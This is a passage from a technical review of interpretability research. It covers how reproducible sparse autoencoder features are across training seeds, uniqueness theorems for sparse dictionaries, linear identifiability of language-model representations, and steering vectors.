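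The shared region is fairly large, however, with about 450 to 500 effective dimensions. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain 59% of the squared length of a typical vector. Agreement between seeds is therefore informative mainly for the leading directions, since a random subspace would capture little of them.

To test whether the proposed mechanism could work, the researchers built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight randomly chosen features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly with every seed. For features in the plane, the reappearance probability was only about 0.25, although the SAEs located the plane itself better than chance.

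Shared planes are enough to produce unstable features, but according to the study, they may not cause every unstable feature in a real network. Unstable features are also not necessarily meaningless. In the simulation, the 20 features in the plane were as real as the other 80, but the SAEs failed to separate them. Uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries specify when such a separation is possible.

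### The disagreement over TopK and ReLU

Different studies also disagree about which SAE design is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. The experiments on GPT-2 support them:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
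| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable but reconstructs activations less accurately. JumpReLU is almost as accurate as TopK at a similar sparsity and has only about a third as many unstable features.

Song and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking. Their ReLU SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.47 on Pythia-160M and 0.57 on Gemma-2-2B, far below the TopK values of 0.82 and 0.79. A change of measure alone is unlikely to reverse differences this large, so the results conflict.

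One likely cause is dead features, which are almost never active. They receive little training, so they tend to keep their random starting directions and match nothing in another SAE. Song and colleagues report many of them in their ReLU SAEs. The ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 can't have had many, because only 0.3% of their features were unstable. Song and colleagues' best L1 penalty on Pythia-160M was also the strongest they tried, so a stronger one might have given a higher score. Researchers could settle the matter by applying both measures to the same SAEs, with and without the dead features.

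### Larger dictionaries

The researcher must also choose the number of features, since the data do not determine it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a canonical set of features as unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller parts). They tested completeness by stitching together SAEs of different sizes. Their SAEs for GPT-2 ranged from 768 to 98,304 features.

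In a stitching experiment, the researcher adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the stitched one now counts it twice. In that case, the researcher can replace the overlapping features in the smaller SAE with the new one. Leask and colleagues added and swapped features in this way to move step by step from a dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288. The error fell on average at each step, which shows that the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

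Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity as a shortcut. In the GPT-2 SAEs, features whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction. For two SAEs on Gemma 2, they used a threshold of 0.4, so a cosine similarity of 0.7 does not indicate the same degree of similarity in every network.

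Some features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and each has an activation of 1, the L1 penalty for the small SAE is 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours combined features even though they add no information.

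To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the feature directions of another SAE. A feature for "Einstein" decomposed into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and the parts tended to resemble features from smaller SAEs. This is good evidence that features in large dictionaries are often not atomic, but weaker evidence that the parts are more fundamental to the network, because the network could respond to Einstein in ways that do not follow from his being a famous German scientist. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

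The effect of dictionary size on seed dependence is inconsistent. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds in larger dictionaries. In the study with reappearance probabilities, enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but increased it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Simulations by Song and colleagues suggest one reason why a large dictionary can vary between seeds. They gave SAEs 160 features to represent data with 80 true ones. The best matches to the true features had an average cosine of 0.95, but the PW-MCC between seeds was 0.77, because several learned features could stand for the same true one. With 80 features for 800 true ones, the average cosine was 0.75 and the PW-MCC was 0.60. Low agreement between seeds can therefore occur whether SAEs recover the true features well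 or poorly.

### More training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether more data makes features more reproducible. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE of the same design trained on 500 million. Like Paulo and Belrose, they required the same partner in both matchings and cosines above 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, the shares of features that matched the reference were:

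| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The share also rose with more data on Pythia-160M and on Qwen3-8B, a larger model. Good reconstruction required much less data. When Ghosh and colleagues inserted the BatchTopK reconstructions into Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved its predictive performance to within 0.7 percentage points of the reference on average. Nearly all of these SAEs' features failed to match those of the reference, which a researcher who judged them by reconstruction alone would not notice.

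The features showed some similarity despite the low match at 5 million tokens. For 67% of the BatchTopK features, the encoder and decoder matchings independently produced the same partner, and the average cosine between matched decoder directions was 0.45. The shorter run apparently moved toward many of the same features without reaching them.

However, the figures do not measure agreement between seeds. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three published examples of matched features, both features have the same position in their dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely unless the two runs had started from the same random weights, which makes agreement more likely. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from one seed.

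It is also unclear whether more data caused the whole improvement. Ghosh and colleagues say they held the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once, but with their batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000. The shorter runs may therefore have had too few updates as well as too little data.

The study of GPT-2 features varied both the seed and the length of training, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With more training, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share continued to grow slowly. In that setting, more training therefore improved reproducibility but did not eliminate seed dependence.

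### Pooling features from several runs

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes a procedure for combining features from several SAE training runs into a dictionary that may be reproducible even if a single run cannot find one. The procedure adds each feature to a pool unless it has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a feature already there. It then estimates how often each pooled feature reappears, uses the 16,384 most likely to reappear to initialize a new SAE, and trains that SAE briefly on about 2 million tokens.

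The resulting SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. A dictionary built from the least probable features did worse than a randomly initialised SAE given the same brief training. The pooled SAE did slightly better on two of four standard tests, which measured how well single features detect known concepts and how accurately descriptions predict activations (0.850 compared with 0.818). It did slightly worse on the other two, which tested targeted interventions.

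The pooled features are more stable largely because the researchers selected them for stability. Reconstruction barely suffered, which is the more informative result. During the brief training, some of the selected features drifted towards directions with lower reappearance probabilities, which suggests that less stable directions help to reduce the error. The method requires several SAEs and cannot correct mistakes that they all share. If sparsity favours a combined "blue square" feature in every run, that feature will be highly reproducible and will enter the pool.

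### Features that only look meaningful

Researchers often use automatic descriptions to judge features. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description, and an evaluator model uses the description to predict whether the feature is active on new passages. The detection score is the accuracy of these predictions. Paulo and Belrose tested each description on 100 passages with the feature active and 100 without, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The features' average score was 0.72.

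Features shared by more SAEs scored higher on average, but some features without a counterpart also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. A feature with a good description may therefore not reappear when an SAE is trained with another seed.

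A high interpretability score is not evidence that the network has learned anything, since features from random networks can score about as well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found this in many settings, across a wide range of Pythia model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights. Reconstruction metrics were similar too. As with the random BERT, different words still produce different activations, so an SAE can find a direction that is active on a particular word, and a language model can describe it correctly. The description is then true of the input text but is not evidence of what the network learned in training. The paper recommends comparing results with random baselines and measuring how abstract the features are.

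At least for GPT-2, seed stability distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which automatic descriptions fail to do. When the researchers who trained the 96 SAEs repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of features that reappeared across seeds fell sharply over a wide range of cosine thresholds, but the automatic descriptions of many features still had high detection scores.

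One description can also fit many features. The SAE with the Supreme Court feature contained another feature, for abbreviated names of places or institutions in legal citations, which scored 0.85. A reader could hardly use the two descriptions to tell which passages would activate which feature. This overlap does not lower the detection score, because the evaluator only has to separate active passages from inactive ones, most of which have nothing to do with legal citations.

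Song and colleagues compared feature descriptions across seeds by asking a language model to rate their similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs of features with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Features with similar directions therefore tend to receive similar descriptions, but the experiment did not test whether features with similar descriptions have similar directions. A stricter test of a description would ask an evaluator to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that activate its closest neighbours in the same dictionary.

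## Conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique

Two SAEs may disagree because their training reached different solutions, or because several dictionaries fit the activations equally well. Mathematicians worked out when several dictionaries can fit the same data long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. They asked whether an activation has only one sparse code for a given dictionary and, separately, whether only one dictionary fits the data. The code is the vector z of feature activations, and it is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero.

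### One activation, two codes

Suppose a dictionary D contains four directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and k is 2. The activation (1.4, 1.4) equals 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second. It also equals the sum of the other two directions. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the activation exactly, yet they have no feature in common. An L1 penalty would favour the second code, because its entries add up to 2 rather than 2.8, but this preference depends on the researcher's choice of penalty and is not determined by the activation.

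Codes that are k-sparse are unique if any 2k columns of the dictionary are linearly independent, meaning that none of those 2k columns is a linear combination of the others. If two k-sparse codes z and z′ gave the same activation, D(z − z′) would be zero. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, linear independence implies that it is zero, so the codes are the same. In the example, 2k is 4, but a plane has at most two linearly independent directions, so the condition fails.

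*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) calls this the spark condition and notes that almost every dictionary satisfies it if the activations have at least 2k dimensions. Confirming it for a particular dictionary is hard, because no efficient general method is known. For a dictionary of 4,096 features with k = 40, a direct check would have to test about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 columns.

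### Codes that tolerate noise

Linear independence does not guarantee stable codes when the reconstruction is imperfect. Two almost parallel features are independent, but a small error can shift an activation from one to the other. Coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two different features, measures this risk. If the coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), k-sparse codes are unique and stable under small errors.

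For k = 40, that limit is 1/79, or about 0.013. But among any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of 0.032 or more, so an SAE of this size cannot meet the coherence condition. Its codes may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness.

The restricted isometry property is less demanding because it considers sets of features together instead of the worst pair. It requires that

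(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z and some δ below 1, so that the length of a code roughly matches the length of the activation it produces. If two k-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within ε, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε. Applying the property to z − z′ then shows that the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). This is 2.2ε if δ is 0.19 and 20ε if δ is 0.99. As with the spark condition, the number of sets to check makes the property impractical to verify.

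### What the data must contain

To determine the dictionary as well, we need data in which each feature occurs in different combinations with other features. Suppose k is 2 and "blue" occurs with "square" in some activations and with "circle" in others. The "blue" and "square" activations lie in one plane, the "blue" and "circle" activations lie in another, and the two planes intersect in a line that gives the direction for "blue". If "blue" occurred only with "square", the data would determine the plane containing both directions but not the directions themselves.

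Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem generalises this argument. For each feature, the sets of active features that contain it must have no other feature in common. Each feature must also belong to the same number of sets, the data must include enough varied codes for each set, and the true dictionary must satisfy a version of the spark condition. Under these conditions, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every data point to within a small ε, with k active features, matches the true one apart from order, scale and an error in the directions that is at most proportional to ε.

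With m features, m(k − 1)B + m data points are sufficient, where B is the number of ways to choose k of the m features. This gives 96 data points for six features and k = 2, but about 10¹⁰² for 4,096 features and k = 40. Much less data may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem also covers only which dictionaries fit the data, not whether training will find one.

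The researcher must also limit the size of the dictionary, because a dictionary with one feature per data point can fit any dataset. Garfinkle and Hillar show that moderately overestimating the number of features weakens the guarantee. If there are 100 true features, each in two sets, a dictionary of 110 features must contain at least 90 of them. If each true feature belongs to five sets, the guarantee drops to 60.

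### A concept that fills a plane

These conditions fail if a network represents a concept by every angle in a plane. Suppose it represents hue as a point on a circle of radius 1, like a colour wheel. An SAE can cover the circle in several ways:

| Directions in the plane | Active at once | Largest error | Why the data do not fix the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, perpendicular, with positive or negative activations | 2 | 0 | They are almost always active together |
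| Three, 120 degrees apart | 2 | 0 | Three directions in a plane are linearly dependent |
| Twelve, 30 degrees apart | 1 | 0.26 | The error is too large to determine their angle |

In each case, rotating all the directions by the same angle gives another dictionary with the same largest error, so more hues would not help identify a single dictionary. With twelve directions, an uneven spread of hues could make some angles better than others on average. With two or three, the reconstruction is perfect at any angle, and only an additional preference, such as an L1 penalty, could favor one angle over another. The data still determine the plane, which may be why the SAEs in the earlier simulation located it better than chance.

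### Training SAEs to agree

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the features. The definition does not refer to true features.

They first prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Their proof constructs a dictionary with two pairs of features in one plane, like the four directions above. For any encoder that uses this plane, there is another that reconstructs the activations equally well but activates different features. The theorem does not show that training tends to produce such dictionaries.

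Nelson and colleagues' positive theorem uses an approximate isometry property, which applies the inequality only to the features active on at least one of two actual inputs, rather than to every possible set of features. Suppose two SAEs satisfy this property and reconstruct almost every activation with an error of at most ε. Suppose also that for every feature there are pairs of inputs that share that feature and no other, that no two features always occur together, and that the strengths of the active features vary enough. Then the dictionaries and codes of the two SAEs approximately agree, and their disagreement vanishes as ε approaches zero. Nelson and colleagues strengthened the assumption about varying strengths after their paper was accepted, because a computer-checked version of the proof showed that the original assumption was too weak.

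To measure how far a set S of features is from isometry, they take the matrix of cosines between the features, compute its eigenvalues λᵢ, and average their squared distance from 1:

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ(λᵢ − 1)².

Two features with a cosine of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, so R is 0.25. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, R averages 79/768, or about 0.10. But R is an average, while δ depends on the most extreme eigenvalues, which are typically near 0.46 and 1.75 for these directions. That makes δ about 0.75.

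Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK SAE in three ways:

- They kept the k activations that are largest in absolute value, including negative ones, so that a direction and its opposite need only one feature. Zhu and colleagues had proposed this earlier.
- They added R to the training loss, computed for the 2k features with the largest activations on an input before the sparsity limit.
- They ran the encoder for five steps, feeding each code back in to help compute the next.

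The experiment used several SAEs of each design, each with 4,096 features and trained from a different seed. The synthetic data came from 4,096 known random directions, and the real data were activations from Pythia-160M with k = 40. In the table, overlap is the number of matched features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

| Design | Synthetic error | Synthetic overlap | Pythia error | Pythia overlap | Pythia mean cosine |
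|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Signed activations | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Signed, with R in the loss | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Signed, with R and five steps | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The full design works almost perfectly on the synthetic data. But part of the gain from signed activations comes from the choice of test data. The true codes contained negative values, which a TopK SAE can represent only with additional features.

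The synthetic data also show why it helps to treat codes and dictionaries separately. With signed activations, replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard sparse-coding algorithm, raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91. The SAEs had therefore found similar dictionaries, but their one-step encoders could not compute the right codes. On Pythia, the same replacement lowered the overlap from 0.63 to 0.40, so a weak encoder is not the main obstacle to overlap there.

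No design improved both reconstruction and overlap on Pythia. Signed activations made the codes more consistent but slightly raised the error. The full design had the lowest error but also the lowest overlap, both on Pythia and on DINOv2, an image model. On Pythia, the full design did better than TopK in both respects when consistency was measured by the distance between matched codes relative to their length, which fell from 0.49 to 0.30. This measure gives more weight to strong activations, so the runs may differ mainly in which weak features they activate.

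Adding R to the loss lowered R on Pythia from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the level for random directions, but overlap also fell. Better isometry is therefore not enough to raise overlap at these error levels. The theorem guarantees close agreement only as the error approaches zero, and an error of 0.15 on activations scaled to length 1 is far from zero.

### Codes that lose true features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* when an SAE would recover the true features if they existed. They assume each activation is a sum of true feature directions with nonnegative strengths. Their SAE uses the same weights to encode and decode and has no offsets.

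In one example, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the activation (0.5, 0.2), because the last two features mostly cancel. An SAE with exactly the right directions gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third looks absent.

The SAE's code reconstructs this activation perfectly and is sparser than the true one. The opposing directions are linearly dependent, so the activation does not contain the lost information, and a better encoder could not restore it. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix many features, and report that this makes SAE features more interpretable. Reweighting cannot help in this example because the reconstruction error is already zero.

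They also prove that an SAE of the right size has a unique best solution, which recovers the true features, in the limit where features are so rare that almost no activation contains more than one. The proof assumes that no two feature directions have a positive cosine. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this. For GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, the maximum is 1,536, far below the 16,384 features in many of the SAEs discussed earlier. The theorem helps explain why sparsity matters but gives no guarantee for SAEs of that size.

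### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is an exact combination of at most K features from a fixed set of "atoms", whose directions must satisfy the lower half of the isometry inequality. If every combination of K atoms occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths, no other dictionary can fit the activations exactly with fewer than K active features. A dictionary with fewer features in total must activate at least 2K of them on some input. Assuming that every combination occurs is a strong assumption, because real text is unlikely to contain them all.

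Another theorem covers SAEs with fewer features than there are atoms. It makes the milder assumption that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other, and that strengths vary. An SAE with m features is then guaranteed to approximately recover any atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. If the frequency of the ith most common atom is proportional to 1/i², that combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1/m. With a constant of 1, the guarantee therefore covers about √m atoms, or only 100 for an SAE with 10,000 features, although Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations.

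They tested three predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector:

- Features in a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 73% of directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of five larger SAEs.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
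- Large SAEs should recover both general features and their special cases. On labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, average recovery was best at the two largest sizes.

In one case, a general feature for the prefix "a" became less recognisable as SAEs grew, then returned in the largest ones. This pattern disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest. An overly strict sparsity limit may therefore cause features to split, much as an L1 penalty favours a combined "blue square" feature.

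The results count against the view that SAE features are arbitrary, but they are a weak test of whether atoms exist. The theorem does not specify its constant and covers only common atoms, so it would be compatible with a much larger share of features failing to persist than the 30% observed. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because they have to be perpendicular and depend heavily on which directions vary most in the data. SAEs trained on an embedding model with random weights would be a harder baseline. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on activations inside language models next.

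They also argue that atoms with correlated activations can produce curved structures, and report that small sets of features recover such structures for dates and colours. But if K is at least 2, their isometry condition rules out three or more atoms in a single plane, so twelve hues on a flat colour wheel could not each be an atom.

### Changing the network to fit the dictionary

A researcher can also adapt the network to the dictionary. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) insert a trained SAE into a language model and freeze both. They then train small additional matrices to make the predictions match those of the original model. On Gemma 2 models, this removed 30–55% of the increase in prediction loss caused by inserting the SAE.

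Other work tries to make the dictionary easier to identify. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a penalty on the cosines between features to the SAE loss, which makes the dictionary almost orthogonal. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning a language model together with such a dictionary as a possible route to identifiability, because low coherence can give each activation a unique code.

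Any uniqueness gained this way is a property of the modified network. Chen and colleagues train the adapted model to match the original's predictions, but it could do so through different internal computations. For JumpReLU SAEs, they adapt only the layers after the SAE, which use its features, so the activations entering the SAE are the same as in the original model. For TopK SAEs, they can also adapt the earlier layers, which changes those activations.

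An explanation of the adapted model is therefore evidence about the original only to the extent that the two work the same way. A researcher could test this by making the same changes to both models' activations and comparing the effects. If a developer deploys the adapted model, the explanation at least concerns the system in use, and what the original did matters less.

### From a known dictionary to a network's own features

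Researchers who generate synthetic data know how many features it has and how many are active at once, and recovery can depend heavily on this knowledge. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 128 known features in which TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. Nobody knows the right k for a language model's activations, or whether these activations are sparse sums of fixed directions.

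Lamsiyah and colleagues also distinguish recovering a specified dictionary from identifying the computations that a network uses. The uniqueness theorems concern only how features combine to produce activations. Suppose the activations contain separate directions for "red" and "orange", and each often occurs without the other. With enough suitable data, the dictionary that contains both could be unique. But if every later layer responds only to the sum of the two feature activations, the network uses a single variable for warm colours, and the difference between red and orange doesn't affect its output. A researcher could discover this by changing the activations. Replacing some red with the same amount of orange would leave the output unchanged, but increasing both could change it.

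## Directions in activation space and steering vectors

Whether a network treats red and orange as separate variables depends on how its later layers use them. At the last layer of a language model, only one simple step remains, so we can work out exactly what the predictions reveal about the activations.

The last layer turns the preceding text x into a vector f(x), and the model also stores a vector g(y) for every token y. The score, or logit, of y as the next token is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Now take any invertible matrix A, and replace every f(x) by Af(x) and every g(y) by (Aᵀ)⁻¹g(y). The scores stay the same, because

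(Af)ᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹g = fᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹g = fᵀg.

For example, f(x) = (2, 1) and g(y) = (1, 3) give a score of 2 + 3 = 5. If A doubles the second coordinate of f(x) and we halve the second coordinate of g(y) to compensate, the vectors become (2, 2) and (1, 1.5), and the score is still 5. A network that computed Af(x) and the rescaled g(y) would therefore make the same predictions on every text.

### When equal predictions imply related activations

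Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if the tokens are diverse enough, two networks that give the same probabilities can differ only by a change of this kind. (The networks can also differ by a vector added to every g(y), which shifts all the scores for a text equally.) If both networks have M dimensions in their last layer, the diversity condition requires M pairs of tokens whose differences g(y₁) − g(y₂) are linearly independent in both networks. This takes at least M + 1 tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, far more than the minimum of 769.

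The proof uses the log ratio of two tokens' probabilities, (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x), which must be the same in both networks. M pairs of tokens give M equations, Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between token vectors in each network. The diversity condition makes L invertible, so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x). The matrix (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ does not depend on x, so the same linear transformation relates the two networks on every text.

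To illustrate the theorem, Roeder and colleagues trained two word-prediction networks on the same text. Each network's last layer had only two dimensions, so they could plot its activations. The two plots looked different, but a fitted linear transformation brought one close to the other.

The theorem relates two learned networks to each other but, as *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out, not to the true latent variables behind the text. Even if two networks satisfy the theorem perfectly, their axes need not correspond to any concept.

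### What a change of basis preserves

Suppose a network represents two texts by the orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). If A doubles the second coordinate, they become (1, 2) and (1, −2), with cosine (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. If the same two vectors were differences between tokens, the inverse transpose of A would halve the second coordinate instead, and their cosine would be 0.75/1.25 = +0.6. Inferring from orthogonality that the network treats two concepts as unrelated would therefore rely on the choice of coordinates, since the cosine could be negative or positive in another network with identical predictions.

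Under the diversity condition, the following properties of the last layer do or do not carry over to every network with the same predictions:

| Property | Shared by all equivalent networks? |
|---|---|
| Cosine between two directions | No |
| Length of a vector, distance between two texts | No |
| Principal components | No |
| Whether two differences are parallel | Yes |
| Whether a linear probe can read off a label | Yes |
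| Number of dimensions that a set of vectors spans | Yes |

A would preserve cosines if it could only rotate, reflect or uniformly rescale the activations, but the predictions do not restrict it to those transformations. This problem does not affect comparisons between features of SAEs trained with different seeds, because both SAEs describe the activations of the same network.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, explain why networks with the same predictions share some linear properties. The difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest" if the log-probability ratios of the two pairs are proportional in every context. If the constant of proportionality is 1, any text that makes "easiest" ten times as probable as "easy" also makes "luckiest" ten times as probable as "lucky". This proportionality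 depends only on the predictions, so it must be the same in all networks that make the same predictions.

Marconato and colleagues also study texts followed by a question. In some networks, the vector for a text followed by "Is the text written in English?" may be a fixed linear function of the vector for the text alone, plus a constant, at least in the dimensions that matter for the answer. A linear probe on the vector for the text alone can then recover the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the network would give if asked. The researchers prove that equivalent networks either all have this property or all lack it. The proof requires the property to involve only the parts of the vectors that affect the scores, which the diversity condition guarantees.

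That condition fails if, for example, the differences between token vectors all lie in a plane within a three-dimensional space. The third coordinate of f(x) then never affects the probabilities, and it could contain any function of the text. Marconato and colleagues prove that in such cases a linear transformation relates only the parts that contribute to the scores, even if the networks have different numbers of dimensions. Two differences that are parallel in one network are therefore guaranteed to be parallel in the other only within those parts.

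This does not explain why researchers often see parallel differences in plots of a network's principal components, since large irrelevant coordinates would dominate such plots and hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues suggest that either the diversity condition holds in practice, or the training algorithm or architecture tends to produce networks without large irrelevant coordinates.

### Networks with almost the same predictions

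Separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem is useful in practice only if it also holds approximately. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that this approximate version can fail. They measure the difference in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two networks' probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of one of them. Standard training also reduces a KL divergence, but the one between the data and the network.

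Their construction gives the label vectors the same length ρ but different directions, and places each input close to its label's vector. In a second network, they swap the positions of the labels and move the inputs along with them. As ρ grows, both networks assign nearly all the probability to the same label for each input, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. But the networks still rank different labels second and third, and no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if one set of activations is a linear transformation of the other, never exceeded 0.001.

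Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in the other. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55, so networks with similar performance can differ internally. The two networks' predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this example doesn't show that networks with similar predictions can differ internally. The classifiers also had only two dimensions for ten classes, so each class could have only a few neighbours. In other experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar activations.

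Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, restore a guarantee by measuring the difference in another way. They shift the scores for each input so that they average zero, and take the mean squared distance d² between the two networks' scores. If both networks have m dimensions, then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ),

where μ is the variance of one network's scores in the least variable of the m directions that they occupy. With m = 50, μ = 2 and d² = 10, the correlation is at least 0.9. If μ is close to zero, the bound says little.

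The two measures treat improbable tokens differently. Suppose one network gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. Their log-probabilities differ by 6.9, but the token adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence. If no probability falls below some minimum τ, a small KL divergence does limit d², but only to 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

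This matters for distillation, where a developer trains a student network to imitate a teacher. The 2026 paper tested it on images of 33 kinds of bird, each with one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of its crest. The teacher had learned both, but the students learned only from the teacher's predictions of the kind of bird. The paper then used a linear probe to try to read the attribute from the students' last layer.

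| Network | Accuracy on kind of bird | Accuracy on attribute | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute difference in scores | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared difference in scores | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL divergence classified birds slightly better than its teacher but lost almost all information about the attributes, for which guessing gives 0.03. A probe that monitored the teacher for some property could thus fail on a student whose answers look just as good. The experiment doesn't prove that KL divergence itself was the cause. The students trained on scores also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher on this dataset, so the student trained on KL divergence had not matched the teacher as closely as it could. Nielsen and colleagues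 have not yet tested language models, and their theorems cover only the last layer.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Researchers usually look for concepts in earlier layers, where they can also test a direction by adding it to the activations. To make a steering vector for politeness, they run pairs of polite and rude prompts through the network and average the difference in activations:

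v = average of h(x⁺) − h(x⁻).

Researchers add a multiple of a steering vector v to the activation h while the network generates text, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the text becomes more polite, this is evidence that adding v can increase politeness, but it doesn't by itself establish that v is the network's direction for politeness.

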